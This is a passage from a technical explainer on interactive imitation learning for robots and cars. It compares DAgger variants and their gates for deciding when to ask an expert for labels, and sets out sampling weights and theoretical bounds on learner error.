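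Such a test shows only that success is possible. On a small grid, a person will nearly always find a path if there is one, but on the cluttered table, the expert might not know a sequence of pushes that works, even if one exists. Running the expert is a safer check, but if the expert is a person, that run is already a demonstration, so the check saves them no work. If the expert is a program, running it as a check is worthwhile mainly when computing time is plentiful and the limit is on how much data the learner can train on.

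### An example with 1,000 start conditions

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 start conditions. The learner fails from 100 of them, and a quick check shows that the expert would succeed from 70 of those. Of these 70 failures, 60 belong to a common *failure mode* (a group of failures that share a cause) and 10 to a rare one. The expert has time for 50 demonstrations.

Drawing start conditions for 50 demonstrations uniformly from all 1,000 gives an average of 50 × 70/1,000 = 3.5 demonstrations from the 70. The alternative is to draw 20% of the start conditions uniformly from all 1,000 and 80% uniformly from the 70. Of the 50 demonstrations, 40 then come from the 70, and the other 10 add an average of 0.7, for an average total of 40.7.

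| Start conditions | Number in pool | Average demonstrations, uniform sampling from all 1,000 | Average demonstrations, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common failure mode | 60 | 3.0 | 34.9 |
| Rare failure mode | 10 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| All others | 930 | 46.5 | 9.3 |

Both failure modes get almost 12 times as many demonstrations as before, so the common mode still gets six times as many as the rare one. The increase matters most for the rare mode, because uniform sampling from the full pool gives it only half a demonstration on average and often misses it altogether.

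These figures assume that start conditions are drawn with replacement, so the 40.7 demonstrations would cover only about 31 of the 70 start conditions. If the expert does the same thing every time, the repeats add little, and drawing without replacement would be better.

Most of the uniform 20% goes to start conditions where the learner already succeeds, but it limits the damage when scores are wrong and may catch start conditions the learner can no longer handle. Luijkx and colleagues include random queries for a similar reason. In their robot experiments, in addition to asking the teacher when it was unsure, the robot asked with a probability of 20% at each decision, regardless of its uncertainty. Without those random queries, they would have had labels only for cases where the robot was unsure, and no direct evidence of how often it was confident and wrong.

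### Undoing the mixture

The 50 demonstrations no longer represent the pool. Cases where the learner fails and the expert succeeds make up 7% of the start conditions but 81% of the new data. *Importance weights* correct for this by weighting each case by its probability of being chosen under uniform sampling, divided by its actual probability of being chosen.

Uniform sampling gives every start condition a probability of 0.001 per draw. Under the mixture, each of the 70 has a probability of 0.2/1,000 + 0.8/70 ≈ 0.01163, and each of the other 930 has 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002. The weights are therefore

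0.001 / 0.01163 ≈ 0.086 for each of the 70, and 0.001 / 0.0002 = 5 for each of the others.

These weights restore the original balance: 40.7 × 0.086 is 3.5 and 9.3 × 5 is 46.5, exactly as under uniform sampling from the full pool. (If we draw the 40 and then the 10 without replacement, the weights change only slightly, to about 0.087 and 4.8.)

The weights can also correct for only part of the mixture. Schaul and colleagues raise each weight to a power, here called γ, that ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction).

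| γ | Weight for each of the 70 | Weight for each of the other 930 | Share of the total weight on the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.24 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.086 | 5 | 7% |

Full correction makes sense for measuring the learner's average loss or success rate over the whole pool. Without it, the learner would look much worse than it is, because four-fifths of the sample are start conditions chosen because the learner fails on them. Full correction also makes sense in training if the learner is too simple to match the expert everywhere and the aim is good average performance. Trained on the uncorrected data, such a learner would give up accuracy on the 930 to gain some on the 70.

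If the aim is to fix the failures, full correction is counterproductive because it returns the 70 start conditions to 7% of the total weight and relies on about nine demonstrations to represent the other 930. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 11 here, so the 50 weighted demonstrations are equivalent to roughly 11 uniformly drawn ones for estimating an average over the pool. The correction matters less if the learner can match the expert everywhere, because the same policy then minimises the loss with or without the weights.

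Schaul and colleagues start γ at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it to 1 by the end of training. They reason that a small bias hardly matters early on, when the agent's data are changing so much, but should be gone by the time the agent settles. Luijkx and colleagues used full correction throughout, so their prioritised learner minimised the same average loss, apart from a constant factor, as it would have under uniform sampling from the same demonstrations. The gain they found must therefore have come from how training minimised that loss. One explanation, from Schaul and colleagues, is that the learner sees an important case many times and takes a small step each time, which suits a neural network better than a few large steps.

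### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an early algorithm whose sampling rule accounted for how serious a mistake would be. The expert was a neural network, and the learner was a decision tree, which chooses an action by applying a series of simple tests to the state. Bastani and colleagues wanted a tree because a program can check the properties of a small tree, such as whether it could ever lose a simple game, far more easily than those of a network.

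A corridor example shows why disagreements need weights. The best reward, T, is near the left end, but an agent has to turn off just before the end to collect it. A slightly smaller reward is at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert at every step except the turn, and it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly T. If a learner had only these two policies and chose the one with fewer disagreements, it would choose the one that earns nothing.

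VIPER runs DAgger, with the expert labelling every state, but resamples the collected data before training each tree. In the notation for cost-to-go, it draws each state with probability proportional to

w(s) = maxₐ Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)),

which is how much worse the worst action is than the expert's, if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner's cost-weighted disagreement can't exceed w(s), and it is zero when the learner copies the expert. A tree that avoids mismatches where w(s) is large therefore keeps an upper limit on its total extra cost low. On the road to the cliff, w(s) is 0 at 100 metres and 1 at 25.2 metres, the reverse of the ranking by squared distance.

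The weight doesn't depend on the learner, so it measures how much the choice of action matters in a state, not whether the learner and expert disagree there. This means VIPER never has to rescore old states after retraining, but it also keeps giving extra weight to dangerous states that the learner has already mastered. VIPER also needs the expert's estimate of how good every action is. Some expert networks already compute these estimates. For others, Bastani and colleagues substituted the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, which measures the network's preferences and only indirectly how harmful a mistake would be.

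They compared VIPER with unweighted DAgger on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. For each score, they looked for the smallest tree that reached it.

| Score in Pong | Smallest tree with VIPER | Smallest tree with unweighted DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is that VIPER prioritizes accuracy in the critical states. This helps a small tree a lot because it can't copy the expert everywhere. The smaller trees were also quicker to check. Testing how far a state could change before a perfect-scoring tree chose a different action took under 3 seconds for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's.

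The comparison covers one game and measures the size of the learner, not the number of labels. Unweighted DAgger also reached a perfect score with a tree ten times as large, so the weights might help much less when the learner has spare capacity. The expert network labelled every state in both methods, so the result doesn't show whether sampling by cost would save a human expert any work.

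## How can disagreement be found without asking the expert about every state?

Measuring action disagreement takes the expert labels that a selective method is meant to save. Most methods therefore use a signal that needs fewer expert labels, such as the learner's uncertainty, and rely on it being high where the learner and the expert would act differently. A *gate* uses such a signal during a rollout to decide whether to call the expert. DAgger also chooses who acts, but it does so with a weighted coin flip that doesn't depend on the state.

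Researchers designed some gates to reduce the number of labels the expert must provide, and others to stop a half-trained robot from crashing. Some of the safety gates don't reduce the number of labels at all.

### Predicting the expert's answer

A second model can learn to predict disagreement. In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho attached a small classifier to the learner's steering network. The classifier takes the network's internal activations for a camera image and predicts whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than the threshold τ. If it predicts that it will, the expert drives, and the state is added to the training data with the expert's label. Otherwise the learner drives and nobody labels the state.

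Zhang and Cho set τ so that about a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe. With this gate, even the first cloned learner drove the test tracks perfectly, and the expert was in control only 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. The images the classifier flagged mostly seemed to show sharp curves or other cars.

Training the classifier also requires expert labels, because its examples have to include the true difference between the learner's action and the expert's. If the classifier wrongly classifies a state as safe, retraining may not correct the error, because only flagged states get new labels after the first round.

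### The spread of several predictions

Other gates do without a classifier and measure how much several predictions for the same state differ. One way to get several predictions from a single network is *dropout*, which switches off random parts of it on each run. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, sampled N actions this way and let the learner act only if

(number of sampled actions within distance τ of the expert's action) / N ≥ p,

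where p is a chosen share. The rule uses the expert's action at every step, so it saves no labels. Its purpose is to keep the learner from acting where its predictions are scattered or far from the expert's.

A year later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble of separately trained networks. The learner acts only if

‖ā(s) − π*(s)‖² ≤ τ and σ²(s) ≤ χ,

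where ā(s) is the networks' average action, σ²(s) is the variance of their actions, and χ is a second threshold. The first condition again needs the expert's action at every step. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on this rule, points out one advantage of a constant supply of expert actions: the robot never has to wait while a person decides what to do. To save labels, a gate has to drop the first condition and rely on the variance alone.

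*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) chooses which states to label after each rollout instead of during it. It ranks the visited states by the variance of dropout predictions and sends the top α percent to the expert. This makes the number of queries easy to plan, but the expert labels the same percentage whether the learner has mastered nearly everything or is performing badly.

### Confident and wrong, or unsure and safe

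The car heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second shows how a gate that relies on variance can fail in both directions.

Suppose that in every demonstration the expert starts braking 35 metres from the edge and brakes at 80%, which stops the car after 31.25 metres. Five networks train on these demonstrations, and all of them learn to brake at 80% whenever the edge is less than 35 metres away. The learner then brakes late and is still travelling at 20 metres per second when it is 25.2 metres from the edge. The expert would brake fully here, but all five networks choose 80%, and the car goes over the edge. Because the networks agree, their variance is zero, and no variance threshold can catch this state because variance cannot be lower than that.

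Now suppose the car is 100 metres away, where the expert sometimes coasts and sometimes slows down a little early. The five networks choose brake settings of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any of these is fine, but their variance is 0.02, so a gate with χ = 0.01 would call the expert.

| Signal | 25.2 m, all networks brake at 80% | 100 m, networks brake at 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance among the networks | 0 | 0.02 |
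| Squared difference between their average and the expert's action | 0.04 | 0.04, if the expert coasts |
| Cost-weighted disagreement | 1 | 0 |

The variance gate asks the expert only in the harmless state. Measuring the true action disagreement would not show which state is harmless either, because the disagreement is the same in both.

Haridas and colleagues occasionally saw their learner make a wrong prediction with high confidence, not ask the expert for the label it needed, and repeat the error. In one experiment, which started with no data, 30 of the 50 rounds ended in similar failures, and they suspected this cycle was the cause. Their remedy is to make the predictors more independent of one another, which is hard with dropout because every prediction comes from the same network.

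Uncertainty can be a better guide than true disagreement to whether the learner should act. Menda and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, comparing a rule based on variance, their measure of uncertainty, with one based on the actual difference between the learner's action and the expert's. They set the thresholds so that both rules let the learner act in the same share of all states. The variance rule let it act in states close to the labelled ones. The disagreement rule let it act in patches scattered across the whole range, some of them dangerous, because an undertrained network will match the expert by chance in some states, though it may no longer match one step later.

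Menda and colleagues then compared the rules on a simulated running robot, with 100 training runs for each threshold. When the rules caused the same loss of performance during shared control, the variance rule produced the better learner. This result depends on the expert keeping well away from danger, so that unfamiliar states are also the risky ones. They acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger on every attempt. A confident learner can still make a large error there, and a rule based on variance alone would not prevent it.

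### Adding the risk of failure

Bottlenecks were the motivation for ThriftyDAgger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that a large difference in action hardly matters while a robot's gripper moves through open space but can ruin a grasp. Their gate therefore adds an estimate of whether the learner will fail:

risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s)),

where Q is the estimated probability that the learner reaches the goal by itself, discounted so that later success counts for less. AggreVaTe's cost-to-go assumes that the expert finishes the task, whereas here the learner has to finish it, so there is no imagined rescue.

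The gate calls the expert if either the variance or the risk is above its threshold. A person chooses a target rate, such as 1% of steps, and each threshold is set so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. Since either signal can trigger a call, the total rate can be up to about twice the target. In a simulated task where a robot arm threads a ring over a peg, variance triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The expert keeps control until the learner's action is close to the expert's and the risk is below its median, so takeovers are fewer but longer.

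After training on the ring task, the ThriftyDAgger learner succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either the novelty signal or the risk signal lowered ThriftyDAgger's score to 49. But the amount of expert data also differed. In successful training rollouts, the person supplied an average of 44 actions with the full gate, 35 without the novelty signal and only 8 without the risk signal. Some of the benefit credited to the risk signal may therefore come from having more labels.

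A risk estimate might not save the car at 25.2 metres. Hoque and colleagues trust the estimate only near the states it was trained on, and they rely on the variance to detect all other states. At 25.2 metres the variance is zero, so the gate classifies the state as familiar and uses the risk estimate, even though the estimate's training data includes no car arriving there so fast.

### The learner's own training loss

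The opposite error is to call the expert where several actions are fine. This is common when demonstrations contain more than one good route. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can go either way around a circle. Where the routes split, some networks in an ensemble predict left and others predict right, so the variance of their predictions is high even though the training data cover this point well.

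Their alternative uses a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until a sequence of actions remains. During training, the network receives expert actions with noise added, and the loss measures how badly it predicts the noise. Diff-DAgger computes the same loss on actions the learner has just produced, adding noise to them many times and averaging the results. In most of the tasks, it calls the expert if this average is above the 99th percentile of losses on the training data for two steps in a row. At the fork in the circle, left and right both resemble the training data, so the loss stays low.

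Lee and colleagues checked whether each gate's requests for expert help coincided with real failures. They trained learners to succeed about half the time and recorded 100 rollouts per task, without letting the expert step in. In one task, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position. The demonstrations came either from one simulated expert or from two that tended to rotate the block in opposite directions.

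| Gate and demonstrations | Failed rollouts with a call | Successful rollouts with a call |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance, one expert | 100% | 89% |
| Ensemble variance, two experts | 29% | 10% |
| Diff-DAgger, one expert | 83% | 8% |
| Diff-DAgger, two experts | 100% | 48% |

The variance gate called for help almost all the time with one expert, but missed most failures with two. This is likely because its threshold was based on the variance in the training data, and two experts with different habits raised that variance so much that the threshold was too high to catch most failures. Conflicting demonstrations can therefore make a variance gate call for help too rarely as well as too often.

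Diff-DAgger also produced better learners from the same number of demonstrations. When the robot had to plug in a charger using camera images, its learner succeeded 84% of the time, against 47% for ThriftyDAgger, 37% for the ensemble gate and 49% for behaviour cloning. However, on this task Diff-DAgger's gate did not trigger in about a third of the failed rollouts. A low loss means that an action fits what the network has learned, but the action can still be wrong.

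### Distance from the labelled states

The networks agree at 25.2 metres even though no demonstration contains a car going that fast so close to the edge. In the demonstrations, cars at that distance had already slowed to 16.6 metres per second. A method that compares states instead of predicted actions could detect that this state is unlike the demonstrated ones.

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, from December 2025, introduced a method of this kind called CRSAIL. It sets its threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that ranks the scores of a sample and uses one of them as a cut-off for new cases. The procedure is as follows:

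1. A first learner trains on the initial demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. This learner attempts the task several times, with no labels from the expert. For every state it visits, a program measures the distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state.
3. The program sorts these N distances from smallest to largest and takes the one in position m as the threshold R, where m is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
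4. In each later rollout, the learner acts from start to finish. Afterwards, the expert labels only the states whose distance is above R, and the learner retrains.

R stays fixed from then on, but the distances shrink as labels fill in the space.

If all the states came independently from one fixed distribution, a new state's distance would exceed R with a probability of at most α, so α would cap the query rate. Here, successive states resemble each other and the learner keeps changing, so that guarantee doesn't hold. The values used in the experiments also show that α isn't a limit on queries. With α = 0.93 and 999 calibration states, R is the 70th-smallest distance, so 93% of the first learner's states count as new. Yet on a task where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, CRSAIL with α = 0.93 made only 28% as many queries as DAgger. Queries fell because the growing set of labels left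 fewer states above even this low threshold. When the researchers lowered α to 0.5, only 60% to 80% of runs reached the expert's level.

This is also why they calibrate only once. If they recalculated R for each new learner, they would keep flagging about the same share of states, however good the learner became.

The main comparison covers three simulated tasks with 25 training runs each. A run counts as successful if the learner's average reward reaches 95% of the expert's at some point during training. Each cell gives the total number of queries as a share of DAgger's, followed by the number of successful runs.

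| Task | CRSAIL | ThriftyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4%, 25 of 25 | 9.8%, 22 of 25 | 10.0%, 22 of 25 |
| Pushing a cylinder | 28.3%, 25 of 25 | 64.5%, 17 of 25 | 54.2%, 25 of 25 |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7%, 24 of 25 | 27.6%, 22 of 25 | 86.2%, 25 of 25 |

DAgger succeeded in every run, but its totals include every label it collected until the end of training, long after the learner had matched the expert. To reach the expert's level, CRSAIL needed about 11% as many queries as DAgger on the pendulum, 45% on the pushing task and 63% on the hopper. CRSAIL's reduction in total queries is larger, but much of it comes from stopping when more labels are no longer needed.

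The hopper was the hardest case for CRSAIL. ThriftyDAgger needed fewer queries there but failed more often. The hopper's expert usually falls after a few hops, so its demonstrations mix good states with states that lead to a fall, and being near a labelled state is only weak evidence that the learner is safe.

CRSAIL never checks whether the learner has learned from the labels nearby. If the learner keeps making the same mistake in a region that already has enough labels, CRSAIL won't request more there. It also needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which would be harder to define for camera images than for the 9 to 23 numbers that describe each state in the three tasks. Because the learner acts alone until the rollout ends, CRSAIL suits a simulator better than a real car where a mistake could be dangerous.

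### Staying close to the expert's path

TubeDAgger also looks at states, but it can hand over control during the rollout. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, compute a *reach-tube* from the expert's rollouts before training starts. For each time step t, the tube gives a region that should contain the expert's state with a chosen probability. The region is an ellipsoid with centre cₜ, radius rₜ and a matrix Aₜ that describes its shape. The gate calculates

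k = ‖Aₜ(sₜ − cₜ)‖ / rₜ,

which is 0 at the centre of the tube and 1 at its wall. The expert takes over when k rises above an upper threshold, such as 0.8, and hands back control when k falls below a lower one, such as 0.5. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. It comes from LazyDAgger, an earlier extension of SafeDAgger that applies two thresholds to a classifier's predictions.

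TubeDAgger lets a learner act differently from the expert as long as it stays on a path the expert might have taken. On four simulated tasks, Lemmel and colleagues counted how often control switched between learner and expert before the learner could do the task alone. TubeDAgger had the lowest count, or tied for it, on all four. The size of the reduction is unclear because they published two sets of counts that don't match. For a four-legged walking robot, one set lists 187 switches for TubeDAgger and 242 for LazyDAgger, while the other lists 10 and 172.

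TubeDAgger performed worse than the other methods on two of the tasks, although the TubeDAgger paper reports that performance stayed the same. Its median reward on the walking robot was 7,740, compared with 8,013 for LazyDAgger and 8,066 for EnsembleDAgger. On a running robot, its median was 9,135, compared with 10,197 for LazyDAgger and 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger. TubeDAgger did better than both on a double pendulum, and all three reached the maximum score on a single pendulum.

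Building the tube takes expert time that the switch counts leave out, because the program that builds it requests batches of expert rollouts. If the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly all the driving and the method turns into behaviour cloning. If it is too wide, the learner gets too little help and stops improving early.

The gate also has to match each moment of the learner's rollout to the same moment in the expert's. A car that slowed harmlessly at 100 metres would fall behind the expert's schedule and could leave the tube. Lemmel and colleagues list this need for time alignment as a limitation and suggest matching the two rollouts dynamically.

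### A person as the gate

A human expert can watch the learner and take over when something looks wrong. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for human-gated DAgger, is built around this idea. The learner acts until the expert takes control, brings the system back to safety and hands control back. Only the expert's actions during the takeover become labels.

A takeover is direct evidence that the expert disagrees with the learner and thinks the disagreement could cause harm. A driver will usually put up with a learner that steers a little differently, but not with one that is drifting towards a parked car. A takeover is therefore closer to a measure of disagreement weighted by potential harm than to a difference between two steering angles.

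Kelly and colleagues' main argument is that people give better labels when they have uninterrupted control, because they can drive as they normally would. People steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds, and adjusting. In DAgger with β = 0, the person's steering is recorded but has no effect on the car. With a higher β, control switches at random between the person and the learner, so the wheel seems to respond late. Drivers may then turn too far, and the learner copies the overcorrection.

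Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger against DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 metres. Each method started from the same 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds, when the person had less control. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the labels. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger learner had no collisions and never left the road, while the DAgger learner collided once and left the road once, but the test was too short to tell the two methods apart.

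Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to test whether the learner was more likely to fail when it was uncertain. They recorded the variance of the learner's ensemble at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. They then started the trained learner from states above and below this threshold, all drawn from the same limited range of positions, angles and speeds. From the states above it, the learner had 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road 20 times as often as from those below. So on this road, higher uncertainty did mean a higher risk of failure, even if some failures came without warning.

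Human gates miss failures that people notice too late. In the cliff example, if the car starts 27 metres from the edge and the learner brakes at 80%, the supervisor has half a second to take over. If the supervisor needs a full second, the car can no longer stop. The labels from that takeover show only full braking on the way over the edge, and none cover the first half-second, when full braking would still have worked. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly. Even when the person takes over in time, HG-DAgger labels only what happens afterwards, so it leaves out the moments just before, when the learner made the original mistake.

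Constant watching is also tiring, and it gets harder with several robots. In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. When participants decided when to step in themselves, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. When ThriftyDAgger requested help, the robots completed 9.2, even though the participants were also playing a card-matching game.

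### Shared control without sharing the controls

Long, uninterrupted takeovers give cleaner labels, but they bring back some of the original problem because the person moves the system along a path the learner might not have followed, so the labels again come from the expert's states. Frequent switching would keep the data closer to the learner's states but make the labels worse. In September 2026, Wang and Kantor proposed in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* to leave the person in full control and add the learner's errors to the recording afterwards.

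The method takes each recorded takeover and estimates how far the learner would stray from it. It shows the learner the observations along the recorded path and compares the actions it predicts with what the expert did next, which gives the directions in which the learner tends to err. To find the size of the error, it runs the learner in a simulator while pulling its actions partway towards the expert's. Without the pull, the learner might take a different route altogether, and its distance from the expert would be a poor measure of its mistakes. The method repeats the run with 13 strengths of pull, then extrapolates to a learner with no pull.

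If Σ is the matrix that describes the direction of the errors and W is the estimated error without any pull, the method scatters new states around the recorded path with covariance

(‖W‖² / tr Σ) · Σ,

where tr Σ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. The scaling keeps the directions and makes the overall spread equal to ‖W‖². A simple controller then calculates a smooth movement from each new state back to the expert's path, and these movements become extra labels. Pomerleau did something similar for ALVINN by shifting camera images and calculating the steering. Wang and Kantor's addition is to set the size of the shifts by the learner's own errors.

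Wang and Kantor tested the method on a simulated two-dimensional robot arm that reaches through clutter. Behaviour cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. After five rounds of takeovers, HG-DAgger reached 87.3% and the new method 89.3%. The new method's average gain over HG-DAgger across rounds was 2.8 percentage points, which was statistically significant over five repeats of the whole process. The method also did about as well as the best fixed amount of random noise, which they could identify only by trying several. Large amounts of noise worked best in the first round but hurt later, when the learner made smaller errors.

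The expert in these experiments was a planning program, which isn't affected by lag and doesn't overcorrect. The study shows that the added states help, but it doesn't test the method with the human supervisors whose difficulties motivated it.

Takeovers helped little in a second task, in which a simulated arm reached for a lever in a cramped engine bay. HG-DAgger got 58.1% after two rounds, compared with 58.0% for behaviour cloning. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left the expert little time to take over. The new method reached 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points.

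## What does theory say about departing from uniform sampling?

DAgger's guarantee is about an average: the learner's error rate over the states it visits, where each state counts as often as the learner reaches it. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, write it in a form that shows where the choice of data comes in. Let Fₙ(π) be the error rate of policy π on the states that round n's learner visits. A policy picked at random from N rounds of learners then satisfies

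J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT · [ min over π′ of (1/N) Σ Fₙ(π′) + regret / N ].

The first term in the brackets is the error of the best single policy available to the learner, which is zero if the learner can copy a deterministic expert exactly. The *regret* is how much worse the successive learners did, in total, than that best policy.

Labeling states drawn uniformly from each round gives an unbiased estimate of Fₙ. If the expert mostly labels states where it and the learner disagree, the learner optimizes a different average, so the guarantee no longer applies directly.

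Even with uniform sampling, the guarantee is only a rough guide. *Physical AI* notes that it depends on low regret and an achievable loss, and doesn't ensure good performance from finite data. The basic finite-data version by Ross and colleagues requires a number of rounds proportional to u²T². For T = 100 steps and u = 5, that is 250,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. In practice, their kart learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

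### The ratio bound

A short calculation limits how much harm a skewed sample can do. Let d(s) be the share of the learner's time spent in state s, q(s) the share of labels that come from s, and ℓ(s) the learner's error there, which is never negative. Then

Σ d(s) ℓ(s) = Σ [d(s) / q(s)] · q(s) ℓ(s) ≤ C · Σ q(s) ℓ(s),

where C is the largest value of d(s)/q(s) over all states the learner visits. If the error under the sampling distribution q is at most e, the error on the learner's own states is at most Ce, and the extra cost is at most uTCe.

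Mixing uniform sampling with another rule limits C. If we draw a share λ of the labels uniformly from the learner's states and the rest by any rule g, then q = λd + (1 − λ)g. Since q(s) is at least λd(s), C is at most 1/λ, whatever g is.

The same calculation works for start conditions. In the example with 1,000 start conditions and a uniform share of 20%, the ratio for the 930 start conditions outside the target group is 5, the same as their importance weight. A learner with an error rate of 2% on the mixture could therefore have an error rate of 10% on the whole pool, if all its errors fell among the 930. If the errors all fell among the 70 in the target group, its error rate on the pool would be 0.17%.

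Cutting the uniform share from 20% to 10% doubles the worst-case factor to 10 but adds only an eighth more selected labels. This bound therefore gives little reason to make the uniform share very small.

If every round of DAgger uses such a mixture, the guarantee above still holds, with Fₙ replaced by the error on round n's mixture and uT replaced by uT/λ. The first term in the brackets may also grow, because the mixture contains more of the states that are hard for the learner. A learner that can copy the expert exactly avoids this increase, because its best achievable error is zero on any mixture.

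Li and Zhang use a similar ratio for another purpose. They assume access to a *covering distribution*, which gives every state at least σ times the probability that any policy available to the learner gives it. Their algorithm draws states from this distribution, labels them at random, and adds them to the training data, which keeps regret low with a practical amount of computation. Their condition is more demanding than the one for the mixture, which only has to cover the current learner's states.

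### What earlier data can protect

A filter that keeps only disagreements sets q(s) to zero wherever the learner and the expert agree. The ratio is then infinite, so the bound no longer limits the error. If the learner agrees with the expert in 93% of the states it visits, the next learner trains only on the other 7%. It could fit all of those labels and still be wrong in the 93%. A network is unlikely to change that much in one round, but the new labels don't prevent it.

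DAgger keeps the data from earlier rounds, which helps where those data cover the learner's current states. For example, a kind of state might make up 10% of the learner's visits and 2% of the original demonstrations. If the learner always agrees with the expert there, the filter adds no labels for those states. With 1,000 labels from demonstrations and 500 from the filter, the demonstrations are two-thirds of the data, and the ratio of the states' share of visits to their share of the data is 0.10 / (⅔ × 0.02) = 7.5. After 9,000 filtered labels, the demonstrations are a tenth of the data and the ratio is 50. Reserving a fixed share of each training batch for the old demonstrations, much as Mandlekar and colleagues did, stops the ratio from growing in this way.

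Old demonstrations can't ensure that the learner keeps acting correctly in states the expert never visited. On the cluttered table, a clumsy push may create an arrangement that appears in no demonstration, and the learner may still choose the right next push. A disagreement filter discards the expert's label there because it matches the learner's choice, so the next learner can choose the wrong push without any increase in its training loss. If a gate didn't call the expert in that state, there is no label to keep.

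### When a skipped label is already known

Active learning has a better justification for skipping labels. Judah, Fern and colleagues explain in *Active Imitation Learning* (2014) that the standard algorithm skips an example only when it can deduce the expert's label from the data it already has. It can add the deduced label to the training data, which therefore remain a uniform sample. Agreement between one learner and the expert doesn't justify skipping an example, because other policies that fit the data equally well may give a different answer.

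The braking car shows how large the saving can be. The expert brakes whenever the cliff edge is less than some fixed distance away, and the learner knows only that this threshold lies between 0 and 100 metres. Labels at 1,000 random distances would narrow the threshold to an interval about 20 centimetres wide on average. Most of those labels are unnecessary, because once the expert has braked at 30 metres and coasted at 40, every answer outside that interval is known. If the true threshold is 35 metres, the algorithm needs labels for only 13 or 14 of the 1,000 distances on average, and it ends with the same interval as it would with all 1,000 labels.

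In general, reaching an error rate of e with uniform sampling takes on the order of 1/e labels. In favourable cases, active learning takes on the order of log(1/e), so each halving of the error takes a roughly constant number of new labels. These cases require correct labels, a perfect classifier among the candidates and a bounded disagreement coefficient. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains the last condition intuitively as requiring that good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of examples. Two braking rules with thresholds a metre apart meet this condition because they disagree only when the distance falls between the two thresholds.

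### From active learning to imitation

An active learner needs a large supply of unlabelled examples from the distribution on which it will be tested. In ordinary classification these are easy to collect. But an imitation learner that needs to do well on the expert's states has to run the expert to find them, and reaching the state at step 50 takes 49 expert actions. Judah and colleagues note that collecting examples this way would use up the labels that active learning was supposed to save.

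They solved the problem by drawing unlabelled states from the learner's rollouts in a simulator. Their first method, based on an algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, trains a separate policy for each time step. An active learner first trains a policy for the initial states. The simulator then runs that policy to produce states for the second step, an active learner trains a policy for those, and so on. The expert labels only the states that the active learners query.

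Their second method, RAIL, trains one policy for all T steps. It runs for T rounds, and in each round an active learner trains on states from the previous round's policy. After the first round, the policy mostly agrees with the expert at step one, so it reaches roughly the right states for step two. The second round then gets step two mostly right, and each later round extends the agreement by one step. If the error rate in each round is at most ε, the final policy follows the expert for all T steps with probability at least 1 − T²ε. Departing from the expert's path loses at most T in reward, so the expected total loss is at most T³ε.

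The table shows how the number of expert labels grows for a task of 100 steps and an allowed extra cost of e = 1 out of a possible 100. It omits constants and the complexity of the policy class, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

| Method and analysis | Order of the number of labels | For T = 100, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, older analysis | T³/e | 1,000,000 |
| Behaviour cloning, Foster and colleagues' analysis | T²/e | 10,000 |
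| RAIL, favourable noise-free case | T log(T³/e) | 1,400 |
| RAIL, if active learning saves nothing | T⁴/e | 100,000,000 |

Judah and colleagues compared RAIL with the best result known at the time, shown in the first row. The later analysis by Foster and colleagues is much more favourable to behaviour cloning, and reduces RAIL's apparent saving here from about 700-fold to about 7-fold. RAIL's advantage still grows as the target e shrinks. The last row shows what RAIL risks by departing from plain demonstrations. Judah and colleagues left open whether some algorithm could keep the exponential saving without ever doing worse than passive learning.

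RAIL is meant for analysis, and it discards each round's labels. The practical version keeps them and selects the state to label by multiplying how much several trained policies disagree there by how common such states are in rollouts, then taking the state with the highest product. The second factor keeps the learner from using its queries on states that rarely occur.

### Noise

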